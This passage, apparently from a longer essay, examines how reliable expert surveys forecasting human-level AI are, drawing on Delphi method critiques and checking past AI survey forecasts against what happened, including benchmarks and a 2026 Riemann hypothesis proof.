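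Feedback is most likely to improve accuracy when some respondents know more than others and those who know less are more willing to change their answers. If nobody knows much, feedback can bring their answers closer together without making the group's answer more accurate. Forecasts of human-level AI may be closer to the second case, because nobody has yet shown that they can predict such an event decades ahead.

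### Can people conform when there is only one round?

A single-round survey such as ESPAI avoids the drift towards the median, so a wide spread of answers is still a useful warning. ESPAI publishes the equivalent of Delphi's first round, whereas according to Sackman most Delphi organisers didn't report how widely the first answers varied. However, ESPAI's respondents form a statistical group, and such groups usually did slightly worse than Delphi groups in Rowe and Wright's comparison.

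Respondents can still see earlier respondents' answers. The 2023 invitation linked to past surveys, and AI Impacts argues that these links were unlikely to attract people worried about extinction, since the abstract of the 2016 paper doesn't mention it and covers only timelines for AI milestones. That is reassuring about who took part, but anyone who followed the link to that paper would have read other researchers' forecasts just before making their own, which could have influenced the dates they gave.

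Any pressure to match earlier results seems to have been weak. If many people had copied the published dates, the forecasts should have stayed close to them. The date for HLMI barely moved between the first two surveys, which could reflect either copying or stable opinions. But it was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, even though the previous results were widely known by then. Authors from the two conferences surveyed in 2022 were also more likely to have seen the survey before than authors from the conferences added in 2023, yet their answers were much like those of the full sample. Individual answers also remain far apart, whereas those in Sherif's groups converged.

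Shared professional opinion is harder to rule out. AI researchers read the same papers, use the same systems and listen to the same colleagues, so their errors probably have something in common. If *n* people have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as precise as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. Nobody can measure *r* for HLMI yet. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI, and their average would be as precise as that of about ten independent people if *r* were only 0.1, or about 95 if it were 0.01.

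LEAP's panelists are more exposed to each other's opinions than ESPAI's respondents, because the same people answer repeatedly and the organisers publish the results between waves. The superforecasters' rating of AI's impact rose to about where the experts' had been. Some superforecasters may have deferred to the experts, but rapid progress in AI is a better explanation than conformity, because the experts' rating rose too. If the two groups had simply been moving towards each other, the experts' rating should have fallen.

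### Nineteen seconds per question

Independent answers have limited value if people barely think about them. Sackman timed himself as a panelist in several Delphi studies. He spent about a minute on each item when he wrote few comments, and about two minutes when he explained his answers at length. According to the instructions for a Bell Canada study of communication services in the home, the 207 items should take no more than an hour. He needed 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per item, and on some pages he averaged only nine seconds. He told the director that he had no confidence in such answers.

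Sackman regarded a complex forecast made in a minute or less as a snap judgment, even when an expert made it. He thought people fall back on stereotypes at that speed. Comments from the 1973 study of multinational computer systems seemed to support this view. One panelist chose an early date because a technology was more or less here already, while another dismissed an idea as utopian and answered "never".

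ESPAI's respondents do not spend much longer on each answer. In 2023, respondents who got the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) had to consider ten events: four named occupations, one occupation of their own choosing, all occupations together and four narrow tasks. Most events required three numbers, so the total was close to thirty. The median time for the whole survey was about 16 minutes. Someone who spent all of it on these events would have had about a minute and a half for each, or roughly half a minute per number. The real figure must have been lower, because the 16 minutes also covered questions about AI's risks, safety research and the respondent's background. That is probably more time than Sackman's figure for each Bell Canada item, but close to his figure for other Delphi studies.

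Sackman assumed that more time would produce better answers. Dalkey tested this by giving students between 15 seconds and four minutes for each almanac question. The average error was smallest at about 30 seconds and somewhat larger at one and two minutes. He had too few questions at four minutes to draw a conclusion. The number of questions also varied between time limits, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference.

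This result doesn't justify a quick forecast of HLMI. Dalkey warned that his experiment didn't show how long people should spend estimating when a technology will arrive. The students couldn't look anything up, so extra time helped them little once they had recalled what they knew. A forecaster with a free afternoon can read about the cost of robots, examine past trends and discover that a first idea was wrong.

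The time respondents spend on a questionnaire also leaves out any thinking they did earlier. A researcher who has thought about human-level AI for years may need only a minute to write down a well-considered date. But probably few respondents have thought about it that much, since only about one in ten said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Some of the others may have thought more about when such machines will arrive than about their social impacts.

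In a survey of thousands, careless errors in opposite directions largely cancel out, but errors from a shared stereotype, such as a quick feeling that full automation "sounds far off", don't. The organisers could test how much haste affects the forecasts by asking a random group to spend an hour on a single question, with time to look up evidence, and comparing their forecasts with everyone else's.

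### Reasons behind the numbers

LEAP's organisers ask for written rationales as well as numbers, which partly answers Weaver's 1972 complaint that Delphi forecasts came without arguments. The fourth wave was open for a month, so panelists had time to do some research, though they may not have used it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panelists' rationales revealed deep disagreements even when their forecasts pointed in the same direction.

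On one question, the median expert expected people with no more than a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040. That is roughly the current share, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some forecasters thought companies would use AI tools and outside contractors in place of junior staff, while others pointed to the wider economy. Junior hiring should recover when conditions improve if the economy is responsible, but it may not if AI is. A government would need different policies in each case, and it could not tell from the 7% alone which one applied.

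The same was true of the boom in AI companies. The median expert expected the leading companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025. Some forecasters attributed high valuations and the rapid construction of data centres to a bubble. Others expected AI agents to raise revenue greatly without more staff.

Rationales are limited evidence of careful thought, because people can choose a number first and find a reason for it afterwards. They are still useful, because a reader can later check whether the reason was right. If a forecaster predicts low junior hiring because of a recession, and hiring is low but the recession never happens, the forecaster was lucky.

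Written reasons still fall short of the debate that Sackman wanted, because respondents don't have to answer objections. The 2022 forecasting tournament came closer, because experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. They still disagreed widely on some of the largest questions, including whether Nick Bostrom would affirm in 2030 that AGI exists. Debate evidently doesn't always produce the kind of agreement that Sherif observed. The gap could mean that both sides had thought hard and weighed the evidence differently, or that neither side had listened to the other.

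Sackman wanted both independent judgments and vigorous debate. Organisers can get both by collecting private forecasts with written reasons, letting respondents debate, then repeating the questions and publishing both sets of answers. Readers can then see how much respondents disagreed before they influenced each other, and what the debate changed. The written reasons help readers judge whether respondents changed their answers because of new evidence or because they were outnumbered.

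Dalkey suggested a way to reduce the median's influence on second-round answers. Organisers could tell each person only where their answer ranked in the group, for example that it was higher than 90% of the others. People with unusual answers would have a reason to reconsider them, but no figure to copy.

ESPAI's organisers could measure conformity without adding a second round, because they already assign different versions of questions at random. They could show a small group of respondents the previous survey's HLMI date just before the question and withhold it from the rest. If the first group's answers clustered around that date, the organisers would know how strongly a published forecast can influence the next one. A third group could see a summary of the main arguments for early and late dates, without any numbers, to test whether arguments alone change researchers' forecasts.

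## How have the forecasts compared with what happened?

Sackman knew of only a few Delphi studies whose forecasts anyone had later compared with events. For the rest, he thought relying on a panel's opinion to predict the future was "strictly an act of faith". He also thought most Delphi items were too vague to check, which weakens his complaint, since organisers can't be blamed for not checking them. Either way, a planner who pays for a forecast has no record to show how far to trust it.

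### Looking back at Delphi

Theodore Gordon, who ran the 1964 study with Helmer, recalls a little-known RAND project on how best to combine the predictions of horse-racing handicappers. RAND could check those predictions within a day. Delphi's forecasts could be checked only much later, and Sackman could cite only a handful of results.

In 1952, Helmer published a forecast of that year's presidential election. After four rounds, his seven panelists had converged on Adlai Stevenson, but Dwight Eisenhower won easily. One wrong forecast is weak evidence against a method, because elections surprise good forecasters too. The convergence is more instructive, because a reader who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the wrong answer more with each round.

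Sackman also wrote that nobody had shown Campbell's Delphi forecasts of economic indicators to differ much from simple extrapolation. This is true, but only because Campbell never compared the two, as Sackman had noted a few pages earlier. The lack of a demonstrated difference is therefore not evidence that the forecasts were poor.

The forecasts in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study have had more time to be proved right or wrong. More than forty years later, Gordon reviewed them in *The Delphi Method*, a chapter for a handbook of futures research. He listed 13 forecasts that were on target, including organ transplants, oral contraceptives, automated translation and more reliable weather forecasts. He also listed five big misses: controlled fusion power, general immunisation by biochemical means, limited weather control, a crewed landing on Mars, and a world population below 6 billion in 2000.

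Gordon's count of 13 out of 18 comes from a review of his own work, and he called the review cursory. He also didn't compare dates, so an event counts as a hit if it has happened, even if the panel expected it decades earlier or later. The population forecast shows that a close forecast can also count as a miss. The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, so a forecast of 5.9 billion would have counted as a miss despite being only about 3% too low.

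Vague items also make the forecast dates hard to judge. The panel's final median forecast for chemical control over heredity was 2000. Doctors began the first approved gene-therapy trial in 1990, and regulators first approved a gene-editing treatment in 2023. The forecast was ten years too late if the trial counts as control over heredity, and 23 years too early if only the approved treatment does.

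The automation panel's question about IQ tests is easier to score. In the last round, the panel's median date for a machine that could score above 150 on a standard printed test was 1990, and the upper quartile was 2000. No computer could do this in 2000. Language models began to do well on written reasoning tests only in the 2020s, so the median was at least thirty years too early. The panel's range had narrowed from 40 years to 16 by the last round, but it ended long before the event.

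Gordon mentions one earlier review, from 1970, in which Robert Ament compared the 1964 forecasts with a Delphi study from 1969. Only five or six years had passed, so few of the forecast dates had arrived. Such a comparison is mostly useful for checking whether a later panel gives the same answers as the first.

### Does asking again give the same answer?

Sackman wanted organisers to repeat their questionnaires later with new panels, and wrote that none had reported doing so. He argued that a questionnaire's results can't predict events better than they predict the results of repeating it, so a method that is unstable in the short run is probably worthless in the long run.

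That overstates the limit. Noise in both sets of answers weakens the correlation between them, but only one set's noise weakens its correlation with actual events. The highest possible correlation with events is therefore the square root of the reliability, or about 0.71 for a reliability of 0.5, which is in the middle of the range Dalkey found.

Sackman also treats every change in answers as a fault. But a forecaster who sees a storm form between Monday and Friday may change the forecast for Saturday, and the change improves it. Answers are unreliable if they change when nothing relevant has happened. To measure this unreliability, an organiser has to question two similar groups at the same time, or the same people again before much news arrives.

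In McLoughlin's 1969 study, two panels dated the same events. Sackman took the results to show a margin of seven years either way, but the correct figure was about five. Gordon has since accepted that one panel's results do not predict another's, and says Delphi was never meant to produce statistically significant results.

ESPAI does much better on this test. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at the two conferences from the earlier survey with those who had published only at the newly added venues. The two groups' dates for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed by about three months. The difference exceeded a year for only three of the 38 events compared, and the largest was six years, for full automation of labor (FAOL). Much of this stability comes from the larger sample, because the average of hundreds of answers varies less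 than the median of fifteen. It also comes from giving both groups the same mixture of question wordings, since differences in wording shift the HLMI date by 17 years.

With so little noise between groups, a large change between survey years needs another explanation.

| Survey | Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years from survey to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 |
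| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 |

The even-chance date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months. Respondents had apparently changed their minds, and they had good reason to. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, a period Grace and colleagues describe as an eventful year of broad progress.

The small change from 2016 to 2022 is harder to judge. If a forecaster gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 and it doesn't, then with no other news the forecaster's 50% date should move later, to the date that previously had a 55% chance. A 50% date that stays the same therefore reflects some encouraging news. But forecasters also shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so anyone who expected in 2022 to be more optimistic about AI's speed by 2023 should have moved the date at once. The sudden drop in 2023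 could mean that ChatGPT was a real surprise or that researchers had been slow to take account of earlier progress, and three surveys aren't enough to tell which.

When Zhang and colleagues went back to the 2016 respondents in 2019, the 49 who answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) both times had moved their date 14 years later. AI news between the surveys doesn't obviously explain this shift. New respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 narrow tasks, even though the 2019 wording was stricter and required somebody to have publicly done the task. If researchers thought AI was advancing faster, one would expect their HLMI date to move earlier too. With only 49 people, the shift may be mostly noise. An organiser could check this by asking a few hundred respondents the same question again after a month, when little in AI would have changed.

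Forecast dates for narrow tasks can also move later without researchers becoming more pessimistic. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys. However, the organisers kept every old task on the list, including those that machines had arguably done already, and their fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey. A task forecast in 2016 for 2021 therefore had to get a later date in 2023, even if every respondent knew that it had been done.

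### Which tasks have come due?

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for narrow tasks about seven years after researchers made them. By his count, the researchers had expected nine tasks to be done by then, and ten had been. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

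The researchers got the overall pace about right but were less good at predicting which tasks would be done first. Someone who knew only that ten of the survey's 32 narrow tasks would be done, and gave each the same 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. This suggests that most of the researchers' success came from getting the total about right, though the comparison isn't fair to them because nobody could have known the total in advance.

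The score also depends on who judges the tasks. Levermore changed his mind about two of them, playing StarCraft and explaining a machine's moves in a game, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Zhang and colleagues had counted only two tasks from the 2016 survey as done by 1 January 2022. Respondents' forecasts implied about four by then, but were uncertain enough to be consistent with anything from one to seven. Language models improved a lot in the 14 months between the two counts, but probably not enough to account for eight more tasks. Researchers had expected slightly more progress than the stricter count found, and slightly less than the more generous one did.

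Forecasts for individual tasks had larger errors. The 2016 and 2019 dates in the table come from Zhang and colleagues, who recalculated the 2016 answers using their own method.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2019 forecast | 2023 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | Mid-2021 | Not asked | By 2033 | July 2019 |
| "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games", with no game-specific knowledge | Late 2033 | 2024 | By 2033 | March 2020 |
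| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2020 | 2022 | By 2033 | Not done by January 2022 |
| Write fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 2059 | 2034 | By 2033 | Hard to establish |
| "Build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing" | Not asked | Not asked | By 2028 | Very probably feasible by 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem "without more input from humans" | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026, with human guidance |

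The forecast date for poker was two years too late. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em, though it never entered the World Series. For Atari, the date given by respondents in 2016 was more than 13 years too late. The date given in 2019 was still about four years too late, although respondents answered only five or six months before DeepMind announced its Agent57 program. Whether Agent57 satisfied the survey item is debatable, because it beat the human scores on a standard set of 57 games, and the item says "all Atari games".

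Researchers in 2016 expected Angry Birds to be one of the first tasks AI would master, but AI had not mastered it by the forecast date. The forecast may still have been right if the task was feasible by then and no leading laboratory had tried it.

The same survey answers can give dates ten years apart, depending on the calculation. For when AI could write a bestseller, the 2016 survey's original paper gave 2049, while Zhang and colleagues calculated 2059.

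### The Riemann hypothesis

ESPAI's organisers added the last item in the table in 2023. It requires a machine to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. VentureBeat reported at the time that researchers gave this an even chance by 2050. In the 2024 survey the date was about 2054.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the Millennium Prize problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

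The item requires the machine to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A professional mathematician's advice on how to attack a problem is more input, so this proof does not meet a strict reading of the item.

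But the forecast was about feasibility, meaning that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to. If an AI system needed help with the approach in November 2026 but had surpassed its helper by the end, a leading laboratory can probably get such a proof without help within a year. Todd had also judged in October that AI seemed to have already solved a problem of this kind. Whether the right year is 2026 or 2028, a forecast of 2050 is more than 20 years too late.

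Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it solved such a mathematical problem. The mathematical solution may have come first, and it was easier to verify than the quality of an unpublished novel.

The researchers' date marked a 50% chance, which allows for the event to happen much earlier, so their forecast wasn't necessarily wrong even though the date now looks far too late. If the chance is the same every year and reaches 50% after 27 years, it is about 7% after three. Events with a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, so a few should be expected among a survey's 39 tasks.

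A single surprise can still change how much to trust each forecaster. Suppose one forecaster gave the proof a 7% chance and another gave it 35%. Because the second thought it five times as likely, a reader who had trusted both equally should now favour the second by five to one. To show that someone's probabilities are wrong in general, a researcher needs many forecasts. If ten unrelated events each had a 7% chance, five or more would happen only about three times in 10,000. AI tasks are related, though, because one better model can complete several at once.

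Another reason for caution about early surprises is that errors in the other direction take longer to discover. In 2026, we can tell that a forecast for 2050 gave too late a date if the event has already happened, but we won't know whether it gave too early a date until 2050 has passed. Until such dates pass, any list of failed long-range forecasts will consist entirely of events that came sooner than expected.

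### A survey that came due in a year

Forecasts with short deadlines avoid this problem because they can miss in either direction. AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, asked people in a survey to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

| Question | Value when people were asked | Median forecast | Result |
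|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
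| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good for a year of such rapid change. Two were almost exact, one was seven points too high, and the other two were 13 and 20 points too low. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, however, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. Eli Lifland reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement, so most had a much better starting point than the table suggests.

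Some respondents gave their answers little thought. Some forecast RE-Bench scores above the highest possible score, which Epoch AI calculates was about 1.82. On Cybench, where the median forecast was furthest off, many respondents stressed how hard the test was and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. A simple rule would probably have given them more accurate forecasts, as Sackman would have expected.

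The revenue forecast was the least accurate of the dollar and benchmark forecasts, at about half the real total. Part of the error came from the questionnaire's starting point of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by about 3.4, which would give almost $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated number accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue multiplied by about 4.8. Respondents greatly overestimated how many Americans would be worried about technology.

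Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to mean much. A fourth forecast, about AI's power to persuade people, was precisely worded but can't be checked because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

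### What do next year's scores reveal about 2047?

Half of the people in the 2025 survey expected HLMI by 2030, and they were about right on benchmarks. The people who expected HLMI after 2030 did about as well, so the benchmark results are no reason to prefer either group's date. Lifland notes that one might "naively" conclude from the first group's accuracy that HLMI is on track for 2030. The respondents were also unusual, since AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

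The two groups could agree about benchmarks but disagree about when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect test scores to rise quickly and still expect HLMI to take decades if they think the tests leave out most of what makes work difficult. RE-Bench, for example, has tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once.

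The date of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also depends on the hardest task, not the typical one. Suppose two researchers give identical, accurate dates for ten software tasks due by 2030, but one expects robots to match the best surgeons by 2035 and the other by 2070. If surgery is the hardest task, their HLMI dates will be 35 years apart, and their accuracy on the ten tasks won't show which date is better. Researchers seem to think this way, since Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship in 2019 between people's forecasts for narrow tasks and for HLMI.

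A forecaster's short-term record still affects how much to trust their long-term dates, because people who repeatedly misjudge the coming year have probably misunderstood the technology. If AI keeps mastering narrow tasks earlier than researchers expected, that is also some reason to forecast HLMI earlier, especially for anyone who had counted those tasks among the obstacles. The Riemann proof should matter a good deal to someone who thought original mathematics would be one of the last things machines learned, but very little to someone whose forecast depended on robotics.

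The HLMI forecasts have barely begun to be tested. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and it did not arrive. That outcome had a 90% chance under their forecast and a 50% chance under a forecast of even odds, so it favours theirs by less than two to one. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027. If HLMI arrives by then, the outcome will favour a 50% forecast over theirs by five to one. If it doesn't, their date of 2047 will be almost as uncertain as before.
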